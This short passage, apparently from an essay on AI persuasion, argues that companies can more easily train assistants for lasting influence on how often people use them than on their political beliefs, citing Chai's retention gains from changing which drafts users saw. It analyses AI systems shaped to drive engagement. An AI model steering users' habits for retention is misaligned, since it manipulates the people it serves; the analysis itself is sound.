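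Companies could more easily select for lasting influence on how much people use an assistant than on what they believe. They already count return visits, and Chai changed retention by tens of per cent by altering which drafts users saw. To select for a change in political views, a company would have to survey its users about politics, or those views would have to affect how often people return.
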